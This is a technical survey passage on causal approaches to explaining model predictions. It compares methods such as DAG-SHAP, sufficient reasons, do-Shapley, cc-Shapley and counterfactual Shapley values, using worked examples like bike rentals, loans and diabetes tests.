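Putting causes first also gives (1/2, 1/2), so this example does not show that edge interventions are necessary. The paper uses another example against putting causes first. The output is X1 × X2, and X2 is X1 times X2's own variation. X1 and that variation are both uniform between 0 and 1, and the input is (1, 1). With the mean output of 1/6 as the baseline, putting causes first gives (1/3, 1/2), while edge interventions give (5/12, 5/12). Intervening on whole variables in all orders also gives (5/12, 5/12) here. Each older method therefore matches edge interventions in only one of the two examples.

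### Does Shapley Flow ignore own variation?

The paper compares attribution methods on efficiency and three other properties. Causality means credit depends on interventions, not correlations. Externality means a variable can get credit for working jointly with its descendants. Exogeneity means a variable gets credit only for influence it does not inherit.

According to the paper, DAG-SHAP is the only one of eight methods with all four properties. This is weaker than a uniqueness theorem, because a method outside the comparison could also have all four. The paper also claims that Shapley Flow lacks efficiency and exogeneity. The claim about efficiency is correct for totals per variable, such as the 8 units in the chain, but the links at every cut add up to 6.

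Shapley Flow can represent the own variation of a downstream variable, like the temperature, with a noise node. The exogeneity charge, that only variables without incoming links make contributions of their own and the temperature's own variation gets lost, doesn't take these nodes into account. Wang and colleagues assume in their uniqueness proof that every variable has one, and they added them in their experiments on real data. In the chain, the temperature's own variation is the 4 units on the noise link. It would disappear only without the noise node, but then a temperature of 3 would be impossible when x1 = 2. The charge fits recursive Shapley values better, since they average the noise out.

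A drawback of noise nodes is that we can't learn that U = 2 without the equation that produces the temperature from the season. Wang and colleagues predict each variable from its causes and treat the remainder as noise. For a yes-or-no variable, many noise values fit the same answer. If the predicted chance of "no" is 30% and the answer was "no", any noise value between 0 and 0.3 could have produced it. Wang and colleagues therefore sample several of these values and average the attributions.

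Different equations can also fit the same data equally well but imply different noise. DAG-SHAP needs only the distribution of each variable given its causes, which is easier to estimate. This is a better argument for DAG-SHAP than the claim that Shapley Flow ignores a variable's own variation.

### Experiments with edge interventions

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* tests DAG-SHAP on simulated data, census incomes and a survey of young men's wages. In the simulation, X1 and X2 are uniform between 0 and 10, X3 and X4 each equal X1 + X2 plus their own variation, and the outcome is X1 × X3 + X2 × X4, which averages about 167. The table gives the mean absolute difference from a benchmark attribution for neural networks:

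| Method | Simulated data | Census incomes | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal, all orders | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Causal, causes first | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also came closest to the benchmark in all three data sets when the model was a set of decision trees. But the benchmark favors it, much as the linear tests favored Shapley Flow. To build the benchmark, the researchers split each variable with several outgoing links into copies with one each. They then calculated causal values with causes first and added up the credit for each variable's copies. Setting one copy is the same as setting one link, so the benchmark is essentially DAG-SHAP calculated another way.

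The results do show how far the older methods are from a link-based attribution. The closest was the marginal rule for the simulated and wage data, but causal values over all orders for the census data. The tests leave out Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values on the grounds that every variable in the data has its own variation, so they don't compare DAG-SHAP with the two methods most like it.

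In a timing test on a graph with 100 variables and 200 links, DAG-SHAP took 57.5 seconds to explain one prediction, using 128 sampled orders and 128 parallel threads. Two independent runs differed by about 5%.

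## Naming a smallest sufficient set of variables

All the methods so far produce numbers. An explanation can instead list the inputs that determined the output, so "the season", "the temperature" and "both" are different explanations. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a sufficient reason, for a classifier with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, as a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, but no longer does if we remove any value from the set. Other papers call this an abductive explanation.

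The definition also works for the numerical chain, where f = 2 x2, the season x1 is 2 and the temperature x2 is 3. The temperature guarantees a prediction of 6, but the season does not guarantee a particular prediction, because the temperature varies around its seasonal average. The temperature is therefore the only sufficient reason, which matches the direct pattern. The choice is harder when the source guarantees the downstream value.

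### When the source guarantees its effect

Suppose x1 = 1 means it is summer and x2 = 1 means the day is warm. Summer days are always warm, but days in other seasons can be warm too. The model predicts high rentals exactly when the day is warm, so its output is x2.

| Summer (x1) | Warm (x2) | Output | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

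We want to explain the output in the last row, which describes a warm summer day. If all four rows count, x2 = 1 is sufficient and x1 = 1 is not, because the third row has x1 = 1 and an output of 0. But that row describes a cold summer day, which never occurs. Without it, x1 = 1 is sufficient too. In either case, the two values together are not a sufficient reason, since we can drop one of them.

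Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined for impossible inputs, so a reason has to guarantee the output only for possible ones. They prove that replacing the model φ with the formula κ → φ, where κ is the constraint, gives the same reasons. The new formula outputs 1 for every impossible input. In the example, the replacement turns the model "x2" into "x1 or x2", which is symmetric in the two variables and so doesn't show that the model uses only the temperature.

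That loss is deliberate. Gorji and Rubin require that reasons not depend on what a model does with impossible inputs, much as Frye and colleagues did for Shapley values. In return, reasons get shorter or stay the same length. For example, a model might return 1 when x1 (summer) and x2 (warm) agree, under the constraint that every summer day is warm. If we ignore this constraint, the reason on a warm summer day has to list both values. With it, x1 = 1 is enough. On a cold day outside summer, x2 = 0 is enough, because a cold day cannot be in summer. The model and the causal direction are the same on both days, but the reason is the cause on the first and the effect on the second. Logical implication can run from cause to effect or from effect to cause, so it is a poor guide to which variable is the cause.

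### Preferring the reason that covers more cases

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, discuss the same example with different labels and call the summer reason "superfluous". They remove it by comparing coverage, the set of possible cases a reason applies to. "It was warm" covers two rows of the table, and "it was summer" covers only one of them. They drop a reason if another sufficient reason covers all of its cases and more, so only the temperature remains.

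Another of their examples makes a good case for naming the effect. An alarm sounds exactly when at least ten of twenty sensors trip, and a model reads only the alarm. If all twenty sensors trip, any ten of them are a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 reasons that do not mention the alarm. Comparing the reasons by coverage eliminates all of these and leaves the alarm.

But this rule selects the more general condition, which can also be the upstream variable. Cooper and Amgoud describe a model that returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, the rule keeps "woman" and drops "pregnant", although pregnancy is the downstream variable.

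The rule can even select an input that the model does not use. Suppose a disease always causes at least one of two symptoms, which never occur without it, and a model returns 1 if either symptom is present. For a patient with only the first symptom, that symptom and the disease are each sufficient for the output, but the disease covers more patients, so the rule selects it. Cooper and Amgoud present coverage as a way to detect "gratuitous correlations" between features and decisions, but in this example it favors such a correlation. Gorji and Rubin had considered a similar preference and decided not to require it, because it can eliminate shorter reasons.

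If summer and warmth always occur together, both reasons cover the same cases, and the methods in both papers keep one of them arbitrarily. There is no better logical basis for choosing, because "output x1" and "output x2" are the same function on all possible inputs, and only the causal direction distinguishes the two variables.

Finding these reasons can be slow. Checking whether a set of values guarantees the output is co-NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Comparing coverage is harder still (Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level up in the polynomial hierarchy), because we must also show that every set with wider coverage fails for some input.

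Cooper and Amgoud therefore also consider reasons that need to hold only in a sample. With m cases and n features, the time to find one grows at most as m × n², or m² × n² if coverage matters. But such reasons can contradict each other outside the sample. For example, one might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that an eagle isn't a mammal because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both.

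### What the listener already knows

Causal accounts of explanation ask what brought the outcome about, and some also consider who is asking. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to the situations that a person considers possible. A set of values explains an outcome if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome holds in every situation the person considers possible.
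2. In each of those situations where the values hold, they are sufficient to cause the outcome.
3. No smaller set meets the second condition.
4. The person does not yet know whether the values hold.

The second condition relies on a separate definition of an actual cause. Roughly, a value is an actual cause if changing it would have changed the outcome, possibly while we hold some other variables fixed.

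In the binary chain, the fourth condition rules out naming the effect to anyone who knows the model. They can infer from a high prediction that the day was warm, so they learn nothing new from "it was warm". Someone who doesn't know the date does learn something from "it was summer", and this explains the prediction if the summer days in question would have been cold in another season. The third condition rules out naming both.

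Someone who knows the date but not the causal model needs to be told that warm weather brings out cyclists. Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include part of the model in this way. They borrow the example of a man with lung cancer who worked for years with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job. On this account, the choice between source and effect depends on what the listener already knows as well as on the causal chain.

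Under the fourth condition, a prediction made on a warm winter day may have no true explanation. "It was summer" is false and "it was warm" is already known, so nothing is left to cite if the causal model has no variable for unseasonal warmth. Halpern and Pearl accept such cases, and point out that naming a hidden cause can make an inexplicable event explicable. For a chain, this means adding a variable for the variation in temperature that the season doesn't cause.

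### Explanations that come with conditions

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that an explanation meant to guide action should also state which variables nobody may interfere with. In the main example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income, so income is a cause of savings, and the deposit accounts for the variation in savings that doesn't come from income.

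An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000. The total is 250,000, so the bank grants the loan. Whether the income and the deposit are sufficient for this depends on the kind of sufficiency:

| Kind of sufficiency | The output follows if we set the listed values and… | Income of 50,000 and deposit of 25,000 | Savings of 45,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | nobody interferes with anything else | sufficient | sufficient |
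| Direct | others may change every other variable | not sufficient | sufficient |
| Strong | nobody interferes with certain safeguarded variables | sufficient if savings are safeguarded | sufficient without that condition |

The difference matters if the applicant hears that income and deposit are enough and then spends 20,000 of the savings. The total falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan.

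Beckers therefore defines a sufficient explanation as a list of values together with a list of safeguarded variables, and prefers explanations in which neither list can be shortened. The binary chain has two such explanations, "it was warm" and "it was summer, provided that nobody interferes with the temperature". Neither is better by this standard, but naming both variables is worse than naming only the temperature.

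Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome, need the same care. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. If savings stay fixed, the applicant would need an income over 100,000 to be approved. If savings grow with income, an income over 85,000 is enough. Both explanations name income, the source, but the second holds only if the applicant keeps saving as before. Beckers proves that these distinctions, and those between the three kinds of sufficiency, disappear when no input causes another.

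An event can also guarantee an outcome without being an actual cause of it. In another of Beckers's examples, a fire sets off sprinklers, which put it out, and the building survives. The fire guarantees this result as long as the sprinklers work. But having no fire would have guaranteed it without relying on sprinklers, so the fire does not count as an actual cause.

This improves on sufficiency alone, but the definitions assume a fully known causal model without randomness. To apply them to a noisy chain, we would have to include the effect's own variation as a variable, as the loan example does with the deposit.

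### Scoring whole sets

Real causes often make an outcome likely without guaranteeing it. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score a set of variables C by how much more predictable the outcome y becomes when somebody sets them to their actual values:

score(C) = 1 − log P(Y = y | do(C)) / log P(Y = y)

The score is 1 if setting the variables guarantees the outcome, 0 if it makes no difference and negative if it makes the outcome less likely. The method tries single variables first, then pairs and so on. It stops at the first size where some set's score reaches a chosen threshold, and returns all sets of that size whose scores reach it.

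Suppose that 80% of summer days are warm and 50% of all days are. For a warm summer day, the season scores 1 − log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.68, and the temperature scores 1. With a threshold near 1, the method names only the temperature. If summer days were always warm, the season would also score 1, and the method would return each variable alone as an alternative explanation. Ice-cream sales, which depend on the temperature, would score 0 because setting them doesn't change the temperature.

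These scores use the causal graph of the world. To explain a model, however, Oesterle and colleagues follow Janzing and colleagues in assuming that no input causes another. The season then scores 0 even if summer days are always warm. So the dispute over causes in the program and causes in the world applies to lists as much as to Shapley values.

They tested the method on a model that predicts credit risk from 21 features. For one high-risk applicant, the method selected age group, housing and job status, while the three features with the largest SHAP values were the loan's purpose, housing and personal status. The prediction stayed stable when they randomized the other 18 features. When they used the SHAP ranking to choose which features to randomize, it stayed stable only up to 16. On average, the two methods preserved predictions about equally well. The main advantage of a set over a ranking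 is that it shows how many features are enough.

The method cannot handle continuous outcomes, and checking every combination takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* avoids both limits by sampling. Its score, probabilistic causal impact, builds on a later version of Halpern's definition of actual causes, which lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values.

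The framework's example of that definition is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have helped. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan and changing her credit does not, so her gender is the actual cause.

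The framework randomly draws many sets of variables to hold fixed, together with sets of possible causes, instead of searching for one fixed set that reveals a cause. For each draw, it runs the causal model once with the possible causes at their actual values and once with alternative values. A variable scores highly if the actual values reproduce the outcome and the alternatives change it. In a benchmark, an exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling continued past 70.

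The paper also compares the framework's scores with causal Shapley values, which use total effects, on a chain with a source, a mediator and an outcome. The source averages 0.5, and each later variable equals the one before it plus noise. In the case being explained, all three variables equal 1.

| Method | Source | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probabilistic causal impact | 0.249 | 0.283 |
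| The same, when the other variable may also stay fixed | 0.186 | 0.319 |

The tie occurs because the mediator has exactly the value that the source predicts. If the mediator were 1.4 instead, causal Shapley values would give the source 0.25 and the mediator 0.65. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* nevertheless counts the tie as a failure to distinguish a direct cause from an indirect one. The paper describes scoring the mediator higher as a convention and calls the reverse "equally principled", so the higher score does not show that effects deserve more credit than their sources. The gap in the last row is larger because holding the mediator fixed blocks the source's only route to the outcome. The two scores in that row also come from different set-ups, because each variable takes a turn as the one that may stay fixed.

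These scores do not have to add up to the prediction, so the mediator's score does not reduce the source's. Even when both scores are high, an explanation may not need to name both variables.

### When both belong in the list

One good reason to name both variables is that the downstream value differs from what the source predicts. In the numerical chain, suppose we want to explain why the prediction is above 5, which requires a temperature above 2.5. The temperature was 3. It would have been 2 with an average season and 1 without its own variation, and both are too low. "It was summer, and unusually warm even for summer" therefore names two things that were both needed. The temperature alone would still be a shorter sufficient reason, but it would leave out where the warmth came from.

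The explanation would leave out the season if the day had been so unusually warm that the prediction would exceed 5 in any season. If the temperature were exactly as expected for the season, there would be no departure to mention.

Oesterle and colleagues used own variation in this way to find faults in a simulated network of ten computer services. They looked for the smallest set of noise variables that explained an error. This set identifies the services that failed unexpectedly, given the state of the services they depend on. When an error had more than two such causes, their method stayed close to 100% accurate, while the alternatives became much less accurate. The simulation defined the correct answer as the set of noise variables that had triggered errors, so the test suited a method that searches for such sets.

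An explanation should also name both variables when each has its own route to the output and the output needs both. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest. Naming one arsonist is enough if either match would have burned down the forest, but not if the fire needed both matches and could also have had other causes, such as lightning.

However, a separate route does not always mean that the explanation must name more variables. Suppose the bike model predicts high rentals only if it is summer and warm, perhaps because more rental stations open in summer. If summer days are always warm, "it was summer" is sufficient, even though the model uses both inputs. If summer days can be cold, neither input is sufficient alone, and the explanation must name both.

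## Explaining the outcome rather than the model's prediction

So far, we have been explaining a model's output, such as a predicted number of bike rentals. We can also ask why the city actually rented out as many bicycles as it did. A variable's credit may then change, because it can influence a prediction without influencing the real outcome. For example, suppose a model predicts flu from body temperature. A hot bath raises the temperature reading and therefore the predicted risk, but it doesn't give anyone flu, so the reading deserves credit for the prediction but not for the illness.

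Causal Shapley values explain the prediction, with v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, put the real outcome Y in place of the model's output:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

They call the resulting attributions do-Shapley values. If Y is itself the output of a model, these are the same as causal Shapley values.

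The two can also agree when Y is a real outcome. In the numerical chain, let the actual rentals be Y = 2 X2 + N, where N averages zero and is independent of the season and the temperature. Setting the season to 2 raises average rentals by 2, and setting the temperature to 3 raises them by 6. The do-Shapley values are therefore (1, 5), the same as for the model f = 2 x2.

This agreement depends on the model having learned the true effects. Suppose sunshine warms the air and attracts riders, but nobody recorded it. The model will then attribute to warmth some of the riders who came for the sunshine. Causal Shapley values credit temperature with all the riders the model predicts from it, while do-Shapley values credit it only with the riders that warmth itself attracts.

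Actual rentals can also differ from the expected number. If they were 7 on our day, the credits of 1 for the season and 5 for the temperature would leave 1 unit unexplained. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) prove in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* that this remainder is the do-Shapley value of the noise N, provided the noise is added to the outcome and no hidden factor links the outcome to its causes.

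### Four axioms for causal contributions

Jung and colleagues derive do-Shapley values from four requirements, with the average outcome set to zero:

1. Perfect assignment: the contributions add up to E[Y | do(x)], the expected outcome when somebody sets every variable to its actual value.
2. Causal irrelevance: a variable gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whatever else somebody has set.
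3. Causal symmetry: two variables get equal credit if setting either one always has the same effect on Y.
4. Causal approximation: for every group of variables, the sum of their contributions comes as close as possible to the effect of setting that group, measured by a weighted sum of squared errors.

Under the fourth requirement, the even split is a compromise between two overlapping total effects, which is a clearer meaning than the appeal to possible scenarios gave it. In the chain, setting the season alone has an effect of 2 and setting the temperature alone has an effect of 6, but the two credits must add up to 6. If both errors count equally, the closest pair is (1, 5), which puts each credit 1 below that variable's total effect.

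Jung and colleagues prove that only do-Shapley values meet all four requirements, and stress that they did not fix the value function beforehand. But the requirements refer to the effects of setting variables, so the theorem won't persuade anyone who wants to measure something else. One requirement, causal symmetry, is also contentious because it gives equal credit to a source and its exact copy, although the copy adds nothing of its own.

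### Estimating the effects from records

A city cannot set the season, so it has to estimate these effects from past days. Statisticians call an effect identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the recorded data determine it. Jung and colleagues show that do-Shapley values are identifiable if no variable is linked to any of its direct effects by a hidden common cause or a chain of them running through other variables. Witter and colleagues later showed that all the values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each variable alone is identifiable. With d variables, this requires checking d effects instead of up to 2^d.

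The example with unrecorded sunshine fails this test because the records mix the effect of warmth on rentals with the effect of sunshine. We could still calculate causal Shapley values for the model, since we can use its formula to compute its prediction at any temperature. Explaining the outcome therefore requires stronger assumptions than explaining the model.

Jung and colleagues offer three estimators of do-Shapley values. One gives more weight to records whose values were unlikely given their causes, one uses regression to predict the outcome, and one combines both and still converges to the true value if only one of the two parts is wrong. In simulations with three causal structures, the combined estimator's ranking of variables had a correlation of 0.8 to 1 with the ranking by true do-Shapley values. For conditional Shapley values, the correlation was −0.74 to 0.52. Because the simulations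 used the true do-Shapley values as the standard, they show that conditional values are a poor substitute for them, but don't test whether do-Shapley values are the right measure.

These estimators need separate calculations for each set of variables. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model of the data and use it to simulate every intervention. They also skip redundant sets. In the chain, for example, setting the season changes nothing once the temperature is set. On a simulated graph with 100 variables, training took 16 seconds. Explaining one case with 1,000 sampled orders took about 21 minutes, compared with 26 without shortcuts.

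Witter and colleagues use the same redundancy to calculate exact values in time proportional to the number of sets with distinct effects. In 156 real data sets, that number was often far below 2^d. The true causal graphs were unknown, so the researchers learned graphs from the data and treated them as correct. The tests therefore measure speed and numerical accuracy, not whether the attributions describe the world correctly.

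### A large breakfast as evidence against diabetes

Do-Shapley values assign zero to any variable that does not influence the outcome, including every symptom of a disease. That is right for someone who wants to know what caused the disease but useless for someone who wants to know what indicates it.

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) look for a measure that credits symptoms without crediting irrelevant features. Their example is the patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. They assume that 15% of patients have diabetes and that blood glucose follows

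glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 0 or 1. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The causal graph is carbohydrates → glucose ← diabetes. Glucose is a collider, which means that two arrows point into it.

Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become related once we know the glucose level. Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 135 and a carbohydrate intake of 100. The reading alone raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 37%. But after such a large breakfast, healthy people average 125 and people with diabetes average 165, so then learning about the breakfast lowers the probability to 0.3%. If we learn about the breakfast first, the probability stays at 15%. The conditional Shapley value of breakfast averages these two changes, which gives about −18 percentage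 points, as if carbohydrates protected against diabetes.

This relation between independent causes of a known effect is called collider bias. Breakfast is a suppressor, a feature that helps prediction by removing noise from another feature. *Trying to Outrun Causality with Machine Learning* (2022) points out that knowing one of the collider's effects is enough, even if the collider itself is not in the data, so breakfast would also look important if a clinic recorded only the sugar in a patient's urine.

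### Observing one feature while setting the others

Martin and Haufe change how the calculation treats the features that are already known, which they call the context. Their method sets the context by intervention but merely observes the feature whose importance it measures:

φ(i) = Σ weight(S) × { E[Y | x_i, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)] }

The weights are the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose level removes the arrows into it, so the breakfast no longer provides information about diabetes and gets zero credit. The glucose level keeps some credit because the method observes it. If the method set the level instead, as do-Shapley values do, the probability of diabetes would not change.

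Their main theorem generalises this result. A path in a causal graph is blocked if it contains a collider and we know neither that collider nor any of its effects. If every path between a feature and the outcome is blocked when nothing is known, the feature gets a cc-Shapley value of zero. The proof works because interventions can block paths but never open them.

The table applies several methods to the same patient. The numbers follow from the equations above, for an ideal model that outputs the exact probability of diabetes, and are in percentage points:

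| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, all orders | −18.3 | 3.6 | −14.7 |
| Conditional, breakfast first | 0 | −14.7 | −14.7 |
| Causal Shapley values of the model's output | −27.9 | 13.2 | −14.7 |
| do-Shapley values of diabetes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley values of diabetes | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

*cc-Shapley* describes the negative causal Shapley value of breakfast as false. It would be false as a statement about diabetes, but it describes the model correctly, because the predicted risk falls if we enter a larger breakfast and leave the glucose reading at 135. Breakfast can therefore greatly lower the predicted risk without affecting the disease.

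The last row also shows a drawback of cc-Shapley values, which need not add up to the change in the prediction. This patient's risk is far below average, yet the only nonzero credit is positive. A reading of 135 is low for someone who has just eaten so much, and the row that puts breakfast first shows this better. But that ordering can leave a useful symptom without credit, as we saw earlier.

Considering each feature alone would also avoid collider bias, but it would miss features that matter only jointly. For example, if the outcome is the XOR of two independent inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, neither input is informative alone. The paper instead uses the product of two such inputs, which doesn't illustrate the problem because learning that one input is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

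Shapley values can also mislead people who are choosing predictors. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) consider the smallest set of variables that makes all others redundant for predicting an outcome, and prove that a variable outside this set can have a larger Shapley value than all the variables in it combined. Removing a variable with a low value may therefore make predictions worse, even when removing one with a high value would do no harm.

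### Tests on simulated patients and real proteins

Martin and Haufe also simulated a case in which body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. Conventional Shapley values assigned negative relevance to a high BMI, as though it protected against the disease. The cc-Shapley values were positive, and in this causal graph they equal the change in risk from learning the BMI alone.

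One study used 3,000 random linear models with eight features to measure how adding one feature as context changed the importance of another. When the added feature was mostly a collider, observing it often changed the other feature's importance greatly, while setting it had almost no effect. The theory predicts this result. The test also used causal graphs learned from the data, so the method did not need the true graph in advance.

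The researchers also used real measurements of eight proteins in human cells and tried to predict the level of one of them, PKA. Another protein, PKC, had slight positive relevance on its own. Its conventional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. Several colliders connect PKC to PKA in the accepted causal graph, so collider bias is a plausible explanation for the difference. But nobody knows the correct credit for each protein, and the researchers calculated the values for 10,000 cases simulated from a causal model fitted to the measurements. The result shows that the choice of method matters in a realistic causal graph, but it doesn't show that the cc-Shapley values are correct.

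### Crediting each variable for its own variation

In their work on intrinsic causal contribution, Janzing and colleagues instead ask how much of the outcome's uncertainty originates at each variable. If a delay of train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C, the intrinsic contribution of B is only the delay that B adds to what it inherited from A.

They contrast this with a document that three authors write in turn. The last author could have changed every section, so an intervention on the final document can affect all of it. But intrinsic contribution credits each author with only the one section they contributed.

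The calculation replaces every variable with the noise terms that produced it. In the chain, X2 = 0.5 X1 + U and Y = 2 X2 + N, so

Y = X1 + 2U + N

Suppose the season has a variance of 4, the temperature's own variation U has a variance of 3, and the rentals' own variation N has a variance of 4. The first two values are consistent with the earlier assumption that the best guess of the season is half the temperature. The variance of rentals is then 4 + 4 × 3 + 4 = 20. The season contributes 4 (20%), the temperature 12 (60%) and the rentals' own variation 4 (20%). For the model's prediction, which has no noise, the shares are 25% for the season and 75% for the temperature.

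In a linear chain, the variances add up. If the noise terms interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they become known, so the method averages over all orders, as Shapley values do. Applying the same average to ordinary interventions on the variables, instead of to their noise terms, would give the season 2 units of variance and the temperature 14, because the temperature would again get half of the variance it inherits from the season.

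Janzing and colleagues define a "structure-preserving" intervention on the variable itself, because noise terms may seem impossible to manipulate. To intervene on temperature, for example, someone would look up the season, draw a random departure from the seasonal norm and set the temperature to the norm plus that departure. Temperatures would still follow the seasons, and the joint distribution of all recorded variables would stay the same.

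The measure depends on which causes the data include. If the data did not include the season, its 20% would be attributed to the temperature. The measure also depends on the equations that generate the data. Suppose Y is the XOR of X and a fair coin toss. X and Y are then statistically independent, just as they would be if Y were the coin toss alone. The intrinsic contribution of X is half a bit of information if Y is the XOR and zero if Y is the coin toss, so no amount of data on X and Y could show which value is correct.

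Janzing and colleagues defend this with the example of an encrypted text, which looks unrelated to the original to anyone without the key, even though the original clearly contributed to it. The defence is convincing where the key exists and somebody could find it, but less helpful for weather or disease, where an analyst may have no way to choose between the equations.

### What would have happened in this case

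An average over the whole population can also assign an effect to a variable that had none in a particular case. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) avoid this in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* by asking what would have happened in the same case if some variables had been different. They follow Lewis in treating an explanation as information about an event's causal history.

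For a set of variables Z, they compare the actual outcome with the outcome the same case would have had if Z had taken the values of a randomly chosen other case:

effect(Z) = E[Y − Y(Z = z′) | the observed values]

Here Y(Z = z′) is the outcome if Z had the other case's values z′ and everything that Z does not influence stayed unchanged. Using effect(S) as the value function v(S) gives counterfactual Shapley values.

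In the chain, if the season had been average, the day's own warmth of 2 would have remained, and rentals would have been 2 units lower. If the temperature had been average, they would have been 6 units lower. The attribution is again (1, 5), because in a linear system a change has the same effect in every case. If actual rentals were 7, the remaining unit of noise would still be unexplained, since it stays the same in the imagined alternatives.

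Lee and colleagues propose three standards for an explanation. Admissibility requires that a variable get zero credit if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with the observations. Explanatory power requires nonzero credit wherever some admissible method would give it, which rules out an explanation that credits nothing. Normality requires that more unusual causes get more credit, other things being equal. For example, if a forest fire needed both lightning and oxygen, lightning explains it better because oxygen is always there.

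They prove that counterfactual Shapley values meet all three standards, but meet explanatory power only in a weak form that allows rare exceptions. The chain contains one such exception, the cool summer day with x1 = 2 and x2 = 0.5, when the temperature again gets no credit even though changing it would have changed rentals.

They tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set. Each digit's hue was strongly correlated with its value, and lower digits had paler colours, so every zero was white. They trained one classifier on the coloured images and another on greyscale versions. The target was the classifier's output, and its causes were the hue and the digit. The hue should get no credit for the greyscale classifier's output, or for the colour classifier's output when the digit is a zero, since changing the hue of a white digit has no effect.

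| Shapley values | Credit for hue, greyscale classifier | Credit for hue, colour classifier, digit zero |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | same as for the colour classifier | same as for the greyscale classifier |
| Interventional, averaged over all images | zero | positive |
| Counterfactual | zero | a range that includes zero |

Conditional values could not distinguish the two classifiers. Interventional values could, but they credited the hue of white zeros because they averaged over images in which hue matters. Only counterfactual values met both expectations.

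A second test used photographs of faces and classifiers that predicted whether a person's mouth was open. Smiling often opens the mouth, so Lee and colleagues trained a standard classifier and another on data reweighted to make smiling and an open mouth unrelated. For a man who smiled with his mouth closed, the smile's conditional and interventional values were positive under both classifiers. Its counterfactual value was indistinguishable from zero for the reweighted classifier and positive for the standard one, as the researchers expected.

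The entry "a range that includes zero" reflects the method's main difficulty, which is that no one can observe the same image with a different hue and everything else unchanged. Many causal models fit the data equally well but give different results for what that image would look like. The researchers could therefore calculate only upper and lower bounds for the digits, and a range that includes zero is also compatible with a small effect. They name identifiability and the amount of computation required as open problems. The method gives a more specific answer about a single case than do-Shapley values do, but the data are less likely to determine that answer.

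## Which answer suits which purpose

If no way of dividing credit is right in general, the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. Chen and colleagues argue this for marginal and conditional Shapley values, and support it with one experiment on loans and another on genes. They found that a different method did better in each, but this result depended heavily on how they measured success.

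### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a site where people lend money to one another. The model predicts the log odds that a borrower will default as a weighted sum of the inputs. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages in the data. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the inputs by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones.

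No ranking could have beaten the marginal one, because in a linear model an input's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction changes when the average replaces its actual value. Ranking by marginal values therefore picks the largest available reduction at every step, as Chen and colleagues note. Ranking by conditional values wastes some steps on inputs that are correlated with important ones but have little weight of their own.

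The measure also assumes that changing one input leaves the others unchanged. In the numerical chain, the season is x1 = 2, the temperature is x2 = 3, and the model f = 2 x2 predicts 6. Setting the season field to its average of 0 leaves the prediction at 6. If the temperature followed the season, as it does in the world, the prediction would fall to 4. Because the experiment changes inputs separately, as the program allows, it cannot help settle whether an explanation should follow the program or the world. It is also a poor guide to what real applicants could do, since nobody can change their age to the average.

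The gene experiment used measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that sets many of its coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average Shapley values, ignoring signs. The ranking by conditional values included more of the 40 genes at every list length. Both rankings beat a random one, which would include about four of the 40 in its first 100 genes.

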